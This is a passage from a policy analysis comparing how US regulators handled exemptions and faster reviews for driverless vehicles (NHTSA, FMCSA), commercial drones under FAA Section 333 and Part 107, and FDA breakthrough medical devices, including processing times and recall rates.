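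The unions and the agency were partly comparing the car with different vehicles. The department argued that the new risks "in many ways exceed" those of human-driven cars that need no exemption. The overall-safety ground requires a comparison with nonexempt vehicles, which now include Waymo's robotaxis. Remote attacks are a risk for both Waymo's and Zoox's cars. If NHTSA had refused Zoox because of that risk alone, Zoox could have put the same software into a car with a pedal and steering wheel and avoided the exemption process.

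The objection about being stranded is stronger, because it follows from the missing controls. A police officer can get into a stalled Waymo and drive it out of the way. A stalled Zoox has no wheel or pedals, so the police may have to wait for the company to move it remotely or send someone. Removing the controls makes some software failures more serious, and a fair comparison has to include this. NHTSA can address this through its conditions, such as requiring staff to be ready to move a stopped car, but it cannot treat the missing equipment and the driving system as entirely separate.

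Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group backed by consumer organisations and insurers, has long called for a "vision test" for driverless cars. Manufacturers would have to show that their systems can detect and respond to other road users, signs and obstacles. A car could pass this minimum requirement and still drive badly in traffic. But the test would apply to Waymo as well as Zoox, and would cover much of what the present rear-visibility standard leaves to the driver.

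Congress is considering a more demanding comparison for trucks and buses. The draft BUILD 250 Act, which a House committee released in May 2026, would require a manufacturer to prepare a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. According to Baker Donelson, the safety case would have to show that the automated vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. It would also have to explain how the system recognises the limits of the conditions it was designed for and how it stops safely when it cannot continue.

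Comparing a vehicle's rate of serious injury with that of human drivers is closer to what the public probably understands by "as safe as an ordinary car", but safety is much harder to prove this way. A manufacturer can measure a stopping distance in an afternoon, but needs many millions of miles of driving to compare rates of serious injury. It would also have to decide whether to use an average driver or a sober and attentive one for the comparison. For a first exemption, a regulator could reasonably accept equivalence for the equipment together with a safety case for the software, as long as it does not present the equipment's equivalence as proof that the software is safe.

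### Eight years of petitions

NHTSA received few petitions for driverless vehicles, and it was slow to decide them. The table shows the main ones.

| Applicant and vehicle | Applied | Outcome | Time from application to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, car without steering wheel or pedals | January 2018 | Withdrawn in 2020 | Two years or more |
| Nuro, R2X delivery vehicle | October 2018 | Granted in February 2020 | About 16 months |
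| GM, Cruise Origin | February 2022 | Withdrawn in October 2024 | About 32 months |
| Zoox, robotaxi | August 2025 | Granted in July 2026 | About 11 months |

NHTSA did not rule on either of GM's two petitions. In the first, GM asked to deploy up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels or brake pedals, according to ProgramBusiness' *U.S. Seeks Public Comment on Zoox Petition to Deploy Robotaxis*. The second was for the Origin, a shuttle GM designed for Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary.

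Nuro had an easier case. Its R2X was a small electric delivery vehicle that carried goods but no people, with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Low-speed vehicles have to meet only one short standard, and Nuro asked for relief from three of its requirements, on mirrors, the windscreen and the backup camera. The camera rule would have required the image to switch off when the vehicle drove forward, to avoid distracting a driver. The R2X had no driver to distract, and switching off the image would have cut off useful information.

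Nuro also used the low-emission ground, so it had to show only that the exemption would not unreasonably lower the vehicle's safety. Its exemption, the first for a driverless vehicle, therefore did not depend on the equivalent-safety test that Zoox later had to pass. It was a useful precedent for removing mirrors, but it gave NHTSA little guidance on how to judge a vehicle that carries passengers at 75 miles an hour.

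NHTSA was only partly responsible for the delay to GM's second petition. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. GM shelved the Origin the following summer. But NHTSA had had the petition for about 20 months by the time of the crash. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the agency had spent years on several such petitions without acting on them, and that carmakers were frustrated.

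In a June 2025 letter, NHTSA (2025) gave two reasons why the Part 555 process, which was designed for traditional vehicles, was especially slow for automated ones. Reviewers had to repeatedly ask applicants for more information. They also tried to write a fixed set of conditions for the whole life of a vehicle whose software would keep changing.

In the letter, NHTSA promised a remedy for each problem. It would publish fuller instructions so that applicants would send the right information at the start. It would also put many of the operating conditions in letters that it could update later, so that it could decide sooner whether to grant an exemption. It expected to decide most applications "within months rather than years".

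The Zoox application is the first real test of that promise. Zoox applied on 22 August 2025, and NHTSA announced receipt about a month later in *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2025). The agency did not ask for comments on the merits until 11 March 2026, after Zoox had answered its questions and filed further documents. The public then had 30 days to comment, and the agency took another 111 days to reach a decision.

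The process took 342 days, counting to 30 July, when NHTSA announced the decision. The stage before the comment period took 201 of those days, or nearly three-fifths, which fits the agency's complaint about going back to applicants. The comment period took less than a tenth, though NHTSA also needed time to read the 120 comments it received. These figures suggest that better instructions could save more time than a shorter comment period.

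Eleven months is a large improvement on GM's experience, but it is only one case. Zoox had already spent nearly three years discussing the same car with the agency, so the reviewers already knew something about it. The application from Robomart, which wants to run a low-speed vehicle without a driver on board, may be a better guide to how long a newcomer will wait. In July 2026, NHTSA was still making its initial evaluation and had not yet asked for comments on the merits.

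The letter also left out a likely cause of delay. An official who does not know how safe a driving system must be has reason to keep asking questions and will not know when to stop, even with fuller instructions. Moving conditions into later letters only postpones the decision on how safe the system must be. NHTSA has promised to publish the letters, but not to seek public comment again each time it changes them.

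### Avoiding the queue

Companies have found several ways to put automated vehicles on the road without waiting for a Part 555 exemption. The simplest is to keep the manual controls, as Waymo has done. The company pays for equipment it does not need when the software is driving and has to design the cabin around a driver's seat, but it faces no federal cap on its fleet and does not need NHTSA's approval before it expands. GM similarly dropped the Origin in 2024 and planned to use a version of the Chevrolet Bolt instead.

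Waymo's route weakens the case for a slow exemption process. The process does not keep unproven driving software off the roads, because a company can run that software in an ordinary car. It mainly delays vehicles with unusual interiors. A regulator that wants to control the software needs a requirement that applies whether or not the car has driver controls.

#### Self-certification

Zoox tried a riskier route, announcing in July 2022 that it had certified its car as already meeting the standards. It said that a team of specialists had supported the decision with physical tests, computer simulations and engineering analysis. NHTSA regarded Zoox as "an outlier in the industry" because it had not sought an exemption (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

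Zoox and NHTSA disagreed about how to read standards that assume a driver. Zoox, quoted in Understanding AI's *Amazon's self-driving unit just hit a major setback*, said its discussions with the agency concerned mirrors, wipers, a defroster and a foot-operated brake pedal, which make sense only for a human driver. On this view, a requirement meant to help a driver does not apply to a vehicle without one. According to Zoox's 2025 request, NHTSA held that a driverless car still needs certain hand and foot controls and visibility aids.

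NHTSA's reading is closer to the text, at least for the brake pedal, since Standard No. 135 requires a foot control and has no exception. Zoox's reading better fits the purpose of the requirements, but if each manufacturer could decide for itself which requirements still had a purpose, companies could use self-certification to grant themselves exemptions with no cap, public comment or conditions.

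The agency was slow to enforce its view. It ordered Zoox to explain the certification in September 2022, opened a formal inquiry in March 2023, and later inspected two of the cars. In December 2024 it sent Zoox a report listing several apparent violations. The inquiry covered 64 vehicles and ended in August 2025, after Zoox applied for and received a demonstration exemption. As a condition, Zoox had to remove or cover any statement that the cars met all the federal standards.

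Zoox gained experience on public roads while the inquiry went on and ended up with an exemption, which might encourage other companies to self-certify. But it spent nearly three years in a dispute with its regulator, and it could not build a paying service on a certificate that NHTSA might reject. An agency that wants companies to apply first should settle such disputes quickly, because the longer they last, the more a company gains by going ahead without an exemption.

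Tesla may raise the same question on a larger scale. It has started producing the Cybercab, which has no manual controls, but as of July 2026 it had not explained how it would obtain regulatory approval, according to Claims Journal. A Part 555 exemption would limit it to 2,500 cars a year, which would not suit its hopes of selling them in large numbers. If Tesla certified the car under the old standards, it would have to explain why its reading of them was better than Zoox's. It could also wait for NHTSA to amend the standards and then certify the car without that dispute.

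#### The demonstration exemption

The Automated Vehicle Exemption Program offers a quicker route for companies that do not need to charge fares. It uses a different provision, section 30114(a), which lets NHTSA exempt vehicles for purposes such as research and demonstrations. NHTSA does not have to make a finding of equivalent safety, and the statutory cap of 2,500 vehicles does not apply. The agency approves specific vehicles for a described project and can change or revoke the permission at its discretion.

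For many years the agency used this power only for imported vehicles. In its letter granting Zoox a demonstration exemption, NHTSA (2025) reported that it had exempted 347 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2024, for 295 projects in 31 states. A company could therefore use the programme to demonstrate a vehicle built abroad, but not the same vehicle built in California. NHTSA explained that the provision had arisen in the context of imports but that its wording did not exclude American vehicles. It opened the programme to them in April 2025.

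Zoox applied for a demonstration exemption on 5 June 2025 and received it on 4 August, after 60 days. Its later commercial application took more than five times as long. The demonstration exemption lasted one year and let the public ride in the cars. While NHTSA was considering the commercial application, it also received monthly reports under the demonstration exemption on how the cars performed.

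A demonstration exemption used this way can supply some of the evidence that a novel vehicle lacks. The two permissions work best if the agency decides beforehand what the demonstration should establish. Otherwise a company can run a long trial without learning whether it is closer to commercial approval. Until July 2026, a Part 555 exemption also could not cover vehicles built before the exemption took effect. NHTSA has changed that rule, so a company may now be able to move its demonstration fleet into commercial service.

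#### Going to court over warning triangles

A company can also challenge a refusal in court, as the driverless-truck developer Aurora did over roadside warning devices. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, federal rules give the driver ten minutes to put out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, at set distances. A truck with nobody on board cannot do this. In early 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, asked FMCSA to let them use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead.

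FMCSA refused the companies' request for an exemption in December 2024, after nearly two years. Its test requires that an exemption be likely to keep safety at or above the level the rule achieves, and the agency found that the companies had not shown this. In January 2025, Aurora asked a federal appeals court to review the decision. That October, FMCSA granted a three-month waiver that allowed automated trucks to use cab-mounted beacons.

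This was a much narrower question than whether a truck can drive itself safely. Researchers can measure how soon approaching drivers notice a beacon, and whether they slow down or change lanes as early as they do for triangles. People could still disagree, because triangles stand some distance from the truck and can warn drivers before a bend or hilltop that may hide a beacon on the cab. An agency could have addressed this by allowing beacons only on certain roads or asking for a trial on them.

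Aurora's case shows that a company will sometimes sue its regulator, despite the worry that waivers make firms too dependent to object. But a lawsuit is a slow way to get permission, because courts normally review only whether the agency gave adequate reasons for its refusal, and if it didn't, they send the application back for another decision. FMCSA changed course after a new administration took office with a policy of speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, so it is hard to know whether the lawsuit made much difference.

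## Clearing a queue of similar applications: drone exemptions under Section 333

The FAA had a far longer queue of petitions for small commercial drones than NHTSA had for driverless vehicles. Between September 2014 and August 2016, it approved about 5,500 of these petitions one at a time while writing a general rule that would make most of them unnecessary.

### What Section 333 allowed

Congress started both processes in the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012. Section 332 required the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, to write a general rule for small drones, those weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg). Section 333 gave the department 180 days to decide whether some drones could fly safely before that rule was ready. According to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 658, FAA Reauthorization and Reform Act of 2012* (2012), the department had to consider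 a drone's size, weight, speed and capability, how close it would fly to airports and populated areas, and whether the operator could see it. If a type of drone posed no hazard to the public or other aircraft and no threat to national security, the department could let it fly without an airworthiness certificate.

That removed the main obstacle to flying for hire, but operators also needed relief from ordinary flying rules. The FAA granted this under an older, general power, which requires the applicant to show that an exemption would benefit the public without reducing safety. Finally, operators needed a certificate of waiver or authorization (COA) from the FAA's air traffic branch to use particular airspace.

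Section 333 refers to "types" of drone, so Congress may have expected decisions about whole classes, but the FAA applied it to one operator at a time. When some commenters asked for class exemptions, the FAA replied in *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), its final rule for small drones, that the Administrative Procedure Act required it to propose a rule, take public comments and consider them before admitting a whole category. On this view, a class exemption would take about as long as a general rule.

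The department also could not use Section 333 to waive the requirements for pilot certificates, security vetting or registration. An estate agent photographing houses with a small drone therefore needed a certificate for flying crewed aircraft. At first the FAA required at least a private pilot certificate, which takes at least 40 hours of flight time. The FAA later conceded that this training brought no significant safety benefit for many drone pilots. The training did not cover how to keep a drone clear of other aircraft when flying it from the ground, or what to do if the radio link failed.

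### What applicants had to file

Astraeus Aerial, a film company, was the first applicant to get through a full review. In May 2014 it asked to film on closed sets with an eight-rotor drone of its own design. According to the FAA's *Exemption No. 11062*, the company submitted a flight manual and a film operations manual. It also had to explain, regulation by regulation, why each aviation rule did not fit and what it would do instead.

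Some of the regulations made little sense for a drone. One required the word "experimental" in letters at least two inches high near the entrance to the cabin, but Astraeus's drone had no cabin and no room for letters of that size. Another required a flight manual on board. Aircraft also had to carry enough fuel for an extra 30 minutes of daytime flight, which would have cut the drone's flights to about 10 minutes. Astraeus proposed to limit flights to 30 minutes or 25% of battery power, whichever came first.

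Other regulations protected people on the ground, so the company had to offer another way to protect them. Outside congested areas, aircraft normally have to stay at least 500 feet from people. Astraeus wanted to fly within 100 feet of the film crew, or 30 feet with permission from the local FAA office. It proposed to close off the set and admit only people who had agreed to the risks after it briefed them.

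The FAA published a summary of the petition and received 86 comments, 50 in favour and 22 against. It asked the company for more information in August and granted the exemption on 25 September, 121 days after the petition. Five other film companies received exemptions on the same day. An archived FAA web page lists their exemptions as summary grants, meaning that the agency relied on its analysis of a similar case, here Astraeus.

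To show that safety would not suffer, Astraeus compared its drone with the helicopters that film companies already used, which are far heavier and carry fuel and a crew. The FAA accepted this reasoning and repeated it in later grants. The argument works well for a film set or a pipeline inspection. It is weaker for a photograph of an ordinary house, because the estate agent would probably not have hired a helicopter, in which case the drone adds a flight instead of replacing a more dangerous one.

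### The queue arithmetic

In early February 2015 the FAA had granted 24 exemptions and had 342 petitions waiting, according to the property news site Inman. Those 24 grants had taken about 19 weeks, or 1.26 a week. At that pace, clearing the backlog would have taken

342 / (24 / 19) ≈ 271 weeks

which is a little over five years. In October 2015 the agency granted 419 exemptions, as Precision Farming Dealer reported from an analysis by the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), a trade group. At 419 a month, the same 342 petitions would have taken about 25 days.

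October was the busiest month in AUVSI's data, which covered the first 3,136 exemptions. The FAA probably granted exemptions even faster in early 2016. *Analysis of U.S. Drone Exemptions 2014-2015* (Gettinger and Holland Michel, 2016) reported more than 1,000 grants in January and February combined.

Both calculations leave out new petitions, which arrived much faster than the FAA had expected to handle at its original pace. The table shows how grants and petitions grew.

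| Date | Exemptions granted so far | Petitions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2014 | 6 | – |
| Early February 2015 | 24 | 342 waiting |
| 9 April 2015 | 137 | – |
| Mid-April 2015 | Nearly 150 | More than 700 received |
| End of 2015 | 2,732 | – |
| Spring 2016 | More than 4,600 | More than 15,000 received |
| Final list | 5,541 | – |

The mid-April figures, from the law firm Thompson Coburn's *Section 333 At 200 Days* (2015), imply that more than 30 petitions a week had arrived since early February. An agency granting one or two a week would never have cleared the queue.

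Over the following year, the FAA received an average of well over 1,000 petitions a month, several times as many as it granted even in October. Faster approval probably encouraged some of them, since a petition is more worthwhile if the answer will come in months. By spring 2016, more than 10,000 petitions had not led to an exemption. Some applicants may have withdrawn or been turned down, but if all 10,000 were still waiting, the FAA would have needed about two years to clear them at its October pace.

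The typical applicant's wait is harder to determine. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) found that early reviews took as long as 215 days. After the FAA changed its process, it met an internal goal of 120 days until a late surge in petitions. But Gettinger and Holland Michel described a standing backlog of several thousand. The FAA granted an average of 349 exemptions a month from August to December 2015, and at that rate a 120-day wait implies only about 1,400 pending petitions. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if most of the backlog built up late, or if the FAA did not count all of an applicant's waiting time.

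### What changed in spring 2015

The FAA sped up mainly by making summary grants the normal procedure. An official still considered each petition, but if the agency had already granted a similar one, it did not repeat the analysis or ask for public comments. According to an agency statement in AviationPros' *FAA Summary Grants Speed UAS Exemptions* (2015), the FAA expected to handle most petitions this way because they fell into two categories, film production and aerial data collection. The law firm Wiley Rein's *FAA Moves to Summary Grant Process for UAS Petitions* reported that the agency granted 69 exemptions between 3 and 9 April, more than it had in the previous six months.

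Contractors went through each petition with a checklist and used a template for the grant. FAA rulemaking staff then did a final review, and the director of Flight Standards approved the grant. Monthly grants rose from 34 in March to 314 in May, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. Gettinger and Holland Michel counted 30 and 249 for the same months. The auditors criticised the contractors' review because it checked what applicants had written without verifying that the applicants could meet the conditions.

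Pro Drones Canada received a typical summary grant. In February 2015 its lawyers asked the FAA to let it use an electric drone called the DT-18 for surveys and inspections. They stressed that the plan closely resembled two earlier exemptions, and offered to accept conditions that the FAA had imposed on others. In *Exemption No. 11524* (2015), the FAA found the circumstances "similar in all material respects" to those of four earlier grants. It did not publish a summary of the petition because the exemption "would not set a precedent".

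The grant contains 31 numbered conditions. One prohibits filming on closed sets, yet the last three apply only to such filming, so the FAA was evidently using standard text. The company waited 91 days, only a month less than Astraeus had waited for a full review. The wait was still long despite the shorter review because each petition had to wait in the queue. The lawyer Nowak (2015) pointed out in *FAA Streamlines Section 333 Exemption Process For Commercial UAS Operations* that the FAA was using summary grants in April to answer petitions from late 2014 or very early 2015.

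The agency also removed a delay that came after the exemption. Holders had needed a separate COA for each block of airspace, and getting one could take up to 60 days. In late March 2015 the FAA began giving every holder a standard "blanket" COA for daytime flights at or below 200 feet, as long as the drone stayed in sight and away from airports. The blanket COA covered most of the country, according to Wiley Rein's *FAA Streamlines Airspace Authorizations for Section 333 Exemption Holders*. The exemptions often allowed flights up to 400 feet, but the FAA did not raise the blanket COA's limit to match until March 2016.

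Around the same time, the FAA began to accept sport and recreational pilot certificates, which are easier and cheaper to get than a private one. It also accepted a driver's licence in place of the medical certificate. This was only a partial remedy, because a sport certificate still takes at least 20 hours of flight time in a crewed aircraft.

### Who received exemptions

Most exemption holders were very small firms. About 90% of the nearly 3,000 companies in AUVSI's analysis had annual revenue below $1 million and fewer than 10 employees. The list kept by the Center for the Study of the Drone (2016) includes large companies such as State Farm, Chevron and the railway BNSF, but also one person in Kentucky who wanted to inspect roofs with a DJI Phantom, a popular consumer drone.

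Gettinger and Holland Michel found that about three-quarters of exemptions listed photography and film, real estate, or both. Farming was less common than forecasters had expected, appearing in 595 of the 2,732 exemptions. DJI made roughly two-thirds of the drones listed.

The petitions also became more alike. Small firms increasingly asked permission to do a long list of jobs, from wedding videos to search and rescue, and often appeared to have copied the list from an earlier petition. About one petition in nine included training, which the FAA did not yet allow. Some applicants may have left it in the text they copied.

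By this stage, once the FAA had exempted one photographer's Phantom, it had almost no new questions to settle about the next photographer's. Pro Drones told the FAA that its future customers might file "substantially similar" petitions to fly the same drone. Each exemption named the aircraft it covered, so holders also had to return to the FAA if they bought a different model. The FAA had issued 204 amendments by the end of 2015, mostly to add drones or uses.

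There were also enough applications to justify a rule. In the earlier example, where each summary grant takes 10 hours, a rule saves work overall after 2,500 applications, and the FAA received at least six times that many. Renewals would have added to the work. Pro Drones' exemption expired after about two years, and thousands of firms on similar terms would have had to reapply from 2017.

### Part 107 replaces most exemptions

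The FAA proposed its general rule, known as Part 107, in February 2015 and published the final version in June 2016. The rule took effect on 29 August 2016. It allows anyone who qualifies as a remote pilot to fly a small drone commercially within fixed limits, without an exemption or an airworthiness certificate. In most low-altitude airspace away from airports, the pilot also doesn't need permission from air traffic control.

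The table compares its original limits with the conditions that Pro Drones received a year earlier.

| | Pro Drones' exemption, May 2015 | Part 107, August 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | DT-18 only, under 55 pounds | Any drone under 55 pounds |
| Top speed | 100 miles per hour | 100 miles per hour |
| Greatest height | 400 feet, subject to the COA | 400 feet, or higher within 400 feet of a structure |
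| Line of sight | Pilot must see the drone; separate observer required | Pilot or observer must see the drone; observer optional |
| Time of day | Daytime | Daytime, and twilight with warning lights |
| Other people | 500 feet away, unless protected by a barrier | No flight over people outside the operation, unless under cover |
| Airports | 5 nautical miles away, unless the airport agrees or the COA allows it | Permission from air traffic control in controlled airspace |
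| Pilot | Certificate for crewed aircraft | Knowledge test and security check |
| Duration | About two years | No expiry date for the permission |

The law firm Cooley's *FAA Releases Small "Drone" Rule* (2016) found "little liberalization" in the operating conditions compared with exemptions, which is fair for speed, height and line of sight. For a small firm, the larger change was in who could fly. A new pilot could qualify by passing a written test, at an estimated cost of $150, without flying lessons or a practical exam. The FAA made this change by creating a new kind of pilot certificate, which it could do by rule but not through Section 333 exemptions. Almost 88% of candidates passed in the first 15 days, according to figures that the aviation lawyer Rupprecht obtained from a source at the agency (*Part 107 Statistics the first 15 days*).

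Operators could apply for waivers from most of Part 107's limits, for example to fly at night. Drones of 55 pounds or more still needed exemptions. Congress repealed Section 333 in 2018 and replaced it with Section 44807, according to the FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted*. The agency has issued at least one exemption under the new section, to a farm cooperative, that covers any drone on an approved list, so the cooperative doesn't have to file a new petition for each model.

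### A bridge to the rule, or a reason to delay it

The FAA described the exemptions as an interim policy that "bridges the gap" until the general rule, Part 107, was ready. They gave thousands of firms a legal way to operate, in some cases 23 months before Part 107 took effect. The agency also cited its experience with exemptions when it explained the final rule.

However, most of the exemptions could not have contributed much to the rule's design, because the FAA had granted only about 30 when it proposed the rule in February 2015. The proposal already included the knowledge test, the requirement to keep the drone in sight and the speed limit of 100 miles per hour, and it did not require airworthiness certificates. The agency later lowered the proposed height limit from 500 feet to 400. The thousands of later exemptions mainly allowed people to work while they waited for the final rule.

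A less favourable reading is that exemptions made it easier for the government to tolerate a late rule. AUVSI argued that case-by-case approval was not a long-term solution and urged the FAA to finish the rule without further delay. Nowak attributed the faster exemptions partly to pressure from Congress, so the agency could answer complaints about access by granting more exemptions. The FAA also had its rulemaking staff review every grant, which took up their time. Existing exemption holders stood to lose from a general rule, since the FAA had advertised legal entry as "a competitive advantage".

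The dates do not suggest that exemptions caused most of the delay. Under the Section 332 timetable, the department was due to finish the small-drone rule by August 2014, before the FAA granted its first exemption. The department later took 16 months to turn the proposal into a final rule, and had to consider more than 4,600 comments in that time. Some observers had expected the final rule to take until 2017. Exemptions may have eased the pressure to finish the rule during those 16 months, but there is no direct evidence that the FAA would have finished sooner without them.

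The record therefore fits better with the view that the exemptions were a bridge to a general rule, although they began two years late and were out of reach for most of the people who wanted to operate drones. Section 333 had called for a decision by August 2012. By April 2015 the FAA had a standard set of conditions it would apply to almost any small operator, and it could perhaps have issued them as an interim rule while it considered comments on Part 107. It used an interim rule for drone registration that December. An agency needs a good legal reason to act before it has considered public comments, and operators would still have needed a pilot certificate for crewed aircraft until the FAA created a new one. But under an interim rule, people who already held that certificate could have started work without waiting in the queue for an exemption.

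## Speeding up review without lowering the standard: breakthrough devices at the FDA

The FAA sped up its drone exemptions by spending less time on each petition. The FDA's breakthrough programme speeds up review of selected medical devices by spending more staff time on each one. Agency staff advise the company while it is still planning its trials, then review its applications before others in the queue.

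### Who qualifies and what they get

Congress created the programme in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, largely by writing into law a scheme that the FDA had started the year before. To qualify, a device must promise more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. It must also meet at least one of four further criteria:

- it represents a breakthrough technology;
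- no approved or cleared alternative exists;
- it offers significant advantages over existing alternatives;
- its availability is in the best interest of patients.

The bar for designation is low, because companies can apply long before they have trial results. In *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?*, a Stanford Law School study, Johnson (2026) explains that the FDA requires only a "reasonable expectation" that the device could be more effective than the usual care in the United States. A company can show this without a clinical study. The agency must grant designation to any device that meets the criteria, and it aims to decide within 60 days. A generous test does little harm as long as designation brings only advice and priority, since the FDA can still reject a weak device when the company applies to sell it.

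According to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* page, companies can ask for "sprint" discussions, meant to settle one difficult question quickly. They can also discuss which data to collect and ask the FDA to agree to a trial protocol. That agreement binds the FDA unless the agency finds a substantial scientific problem, so the company is less likely to pay for a trial that the agency later rejects.

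Besides giving advice, the FDA may accept a breakthrough device trial that measures a surrogate endpoint, such as a change on a scan, instead of an outcome that patients notice. For the riskiest devices, it may also accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks, let the company collect some data after sales begin, and delay inspecting the factory. The legal standard, a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, stays the same, but the FDA can decide that a breakthrough device meets it on weaker evidence.

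Weak evidence is fairly common among breakthrough devices. Kushal Kadakia and colleagues studied 75 breakthrough devices for treatment that the FDA authorised between January 2016 and September 2024, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. One in three relied on surrogate endpoints, one in eight had no comparator in its effectiveness testing, and one in seven missed its main effectiveness target. Breakthrough designation may not be the reason, because weak trials are also common outside the programme. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier finding that only 27% of the studies supporting approved cardiovascular devices were randomised.

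### Three routes to market

A company with a designation still has to take one of the three ordinary routes to market. The table shows what each requires. The decision times come from *Regulatory landscape of accelerated approval pathways for medical devices*, which covers breakthrough decisions from 2018 to 2024.

| Route | Type of device | What the company must show | Usual evidence | Mean days to a decision (breakthrough / other) |
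|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | High risk, such as a new heart valve | The device is safe and effective | Clinical trials | 230 / 399 |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no comparable predecessor | General rules, with special controls if needed, can manage the risks | Laboratory tests, sometimes with clinical trials | 262 / 338 |
| 510(k) | Usually moderate risk, with a predecessor on the market | The device is substantially equivalent to the predecessor | Laboratory tests, often without a clinical trial | 152 / 150 |

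On average, breakthrough devices got a decision 169 days sooner under premarket approval and 76 days sooner under De Novo, but no sooner under 510(k). These averages do not adjust for differences between the devices. The lack of a gain under 510(k) limits what priority review can achieve, because that is now the main route. It accounted for over half of the breakthrough devices authorised in 2024, according to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls*, and for 15 of the 25 authorised in the first half of 2026, based on the submission numbers on the FDA page. If designation saves 510(k) applicants time, it must do so before they apply, through better-planned studies.

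Companies also want the label for other reasons. Johnson cites reporting by the health news site STAT that some firms withdrew finished marketing applications so they could apply for designation first. Investors value the designation, and in January 2021 the government issued a rule that would have given almost every authorised breakthrough device up to four years of Medicare coverage. The government retracted the rule later that year and in 2024 replaced it with a scheme that takes about five devices a year. The FDA set a low bar for a status that was supposed to bring only help with an application, and that bar is harder to defend once public money depends on it.

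### Why so few designations have led to authorisation

By the end of 2025 the FDA had granted 1,246 designations and 185 marketing authorisations for breakthrough devices. By 30 June 2026 the totals on the agency's programme page were 1,320 and 210, or about one authorisation for every six designations.

Much of the gap comes from timing. Johnson found an average of 3.2 years between designation and authorisation among 46 devices with a known designation date, and most designations are fairly recent. MedTech Dive reported that they peaked at 206 in the 2021 financial year and have since ranged from 145 to 166 a year. A fairer comparison would be between the 210 authorisations and the designations granted at least 3.2 years earlier. The FDA had granted about 800 by spring 2023, which gives a ratio of about 26% instead of 16%. Even this probably understates the eventual share, because the 3.2-year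 average excludes devices still in development.

Some designated devices will never reach the market, and some should not. A company may run out of money, or its trial may show that the device does not work. The FDA also leaves a device off its list of authorised breakthrough devices if it authorises the device for a use other than the designated one. A much higher ratio of authorisations to designations could be a bad sign, since it might mean that the agency was designating only nearly finished products or was reluctant to refuse a device it had already called a breakthrough.

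Outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations matters most. The FDA generally cannot disclose a designation before it authorises the device, unless the company has already done so. Roughly 1,100 designations therefore have no public outcome. The agency could publish, for each year's designations, how many devices it has authorised, how many it has refused and how many the companies have abandoned. Those totals would not identify any product, and they would be much more informative than the overall ratio.

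### Recalls

Johnson checked the FDA's list of authorised breakthrough devices against its recall database. By mid-2025, 17 of the 160 devices, or about one in ten, had been recalled. A recall does not always remove a product from sale, since the company may be able to correct the fault. For 16 of the devices, the recalls were in the FDA's middle category, which generally covers problems that may cause temporary or reversible harm. The other device, Medtronic's Harmony heart valve, had a recall in the most serious category because it could break away from the catheter that surgeons use to place it. The fault affected six patients and injured at least one.

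A recall rate of one in ten is close to the rate for ordinary devices. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found that 11% of all devices the FDA cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2023 had been recalled. For devices from 2008 to 2017, Dubin and colleagues found rates of 10.7% under 510(k) and 27.1% under premarket approval. Roughly a third of the 160 breakthrough devices went through premarket approval, where recalls are more common, so their record looks good at first.

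But they had had much less time to go wrong. The FDA authorised 96 of the 160 after the start of 2023, whereas the median follow-up in the study by Dhawan and colleagues was 9.6 years. A rough way to correct for this is to count device-years, where one device on the market for one year is one device-year. Johnson's yearly totals imply that the 160 devices had accumulated about 400 device-years by mid-2025, so the recall rate was

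17 / 400 ≈ 4.3 per 100 device-years

The nine-year results from Dubin and colleagues work out to about 1.5 per 100 device-years for 510(k) and 4.3 for premarket approval. If a third of a group's devices went through premarket approval and the rest through 510(k), the group's rate should therefore be about 2.5.

On this estimate, breakthrough devices have more recalls than similar devices, but 17 is a small number, and the method assumes that recalls are equally likely at any age. If faults tend to appear early, a young group of devices will look worse than it is. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. It covered 193 devices, about 35% of which had serious recalls, and the median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years. The study also compared devices by breakthrough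 status, and *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reported no significant link between that status and recalls.

An earlier FDA scheme for priority review had a worse record. RAPS reported that, among high-risk devices approved from 2005 to 2015, 62.1% of those with priority review had recalls, compared with 29.9% of the rest. But only 29 devices had priority review. The FDA selected them partly because they were new, so novelty could explain the difference as easily as faster review. The same problem affects any comparison between selected applicants and everyone else.

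There is some evidence that weak testing matters for AI devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 such devices had been recalled, typically a little over a year after authorisation. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found that recalls were more likely when information on the supporting clinical studies was missing. Companies that skip trials may also be careless in other ways, which could explain some of the recalls, but a regulator who wants to speed up review still has reason to save time somewhere other than in the trials.

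Johnson is mainly concerned with who bears the cost when a breakthrough device injures someone. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that premarket approval protects manufacturers from many injury claims under state law, because the FDA has examined the safety of that device. Devices cleared through 510(k) lack this protection, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether De Novo devices have it. The Cures Act does not address the question, so a company could probably win approval on thinner evidence and still keep a protection that the Court based on rigorous review. Johnson proposes to weaken manufacturers' protection for breakthrough devices and have the FDA supervise the devices more closely, but does not think the recalls so far justify drastic reform. The argument is strong wherever an agency lets a company postpone its safety studies, since patients then bear more of the risk when they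 are least able to recover damages.

### How De Novo turns one decision into a category

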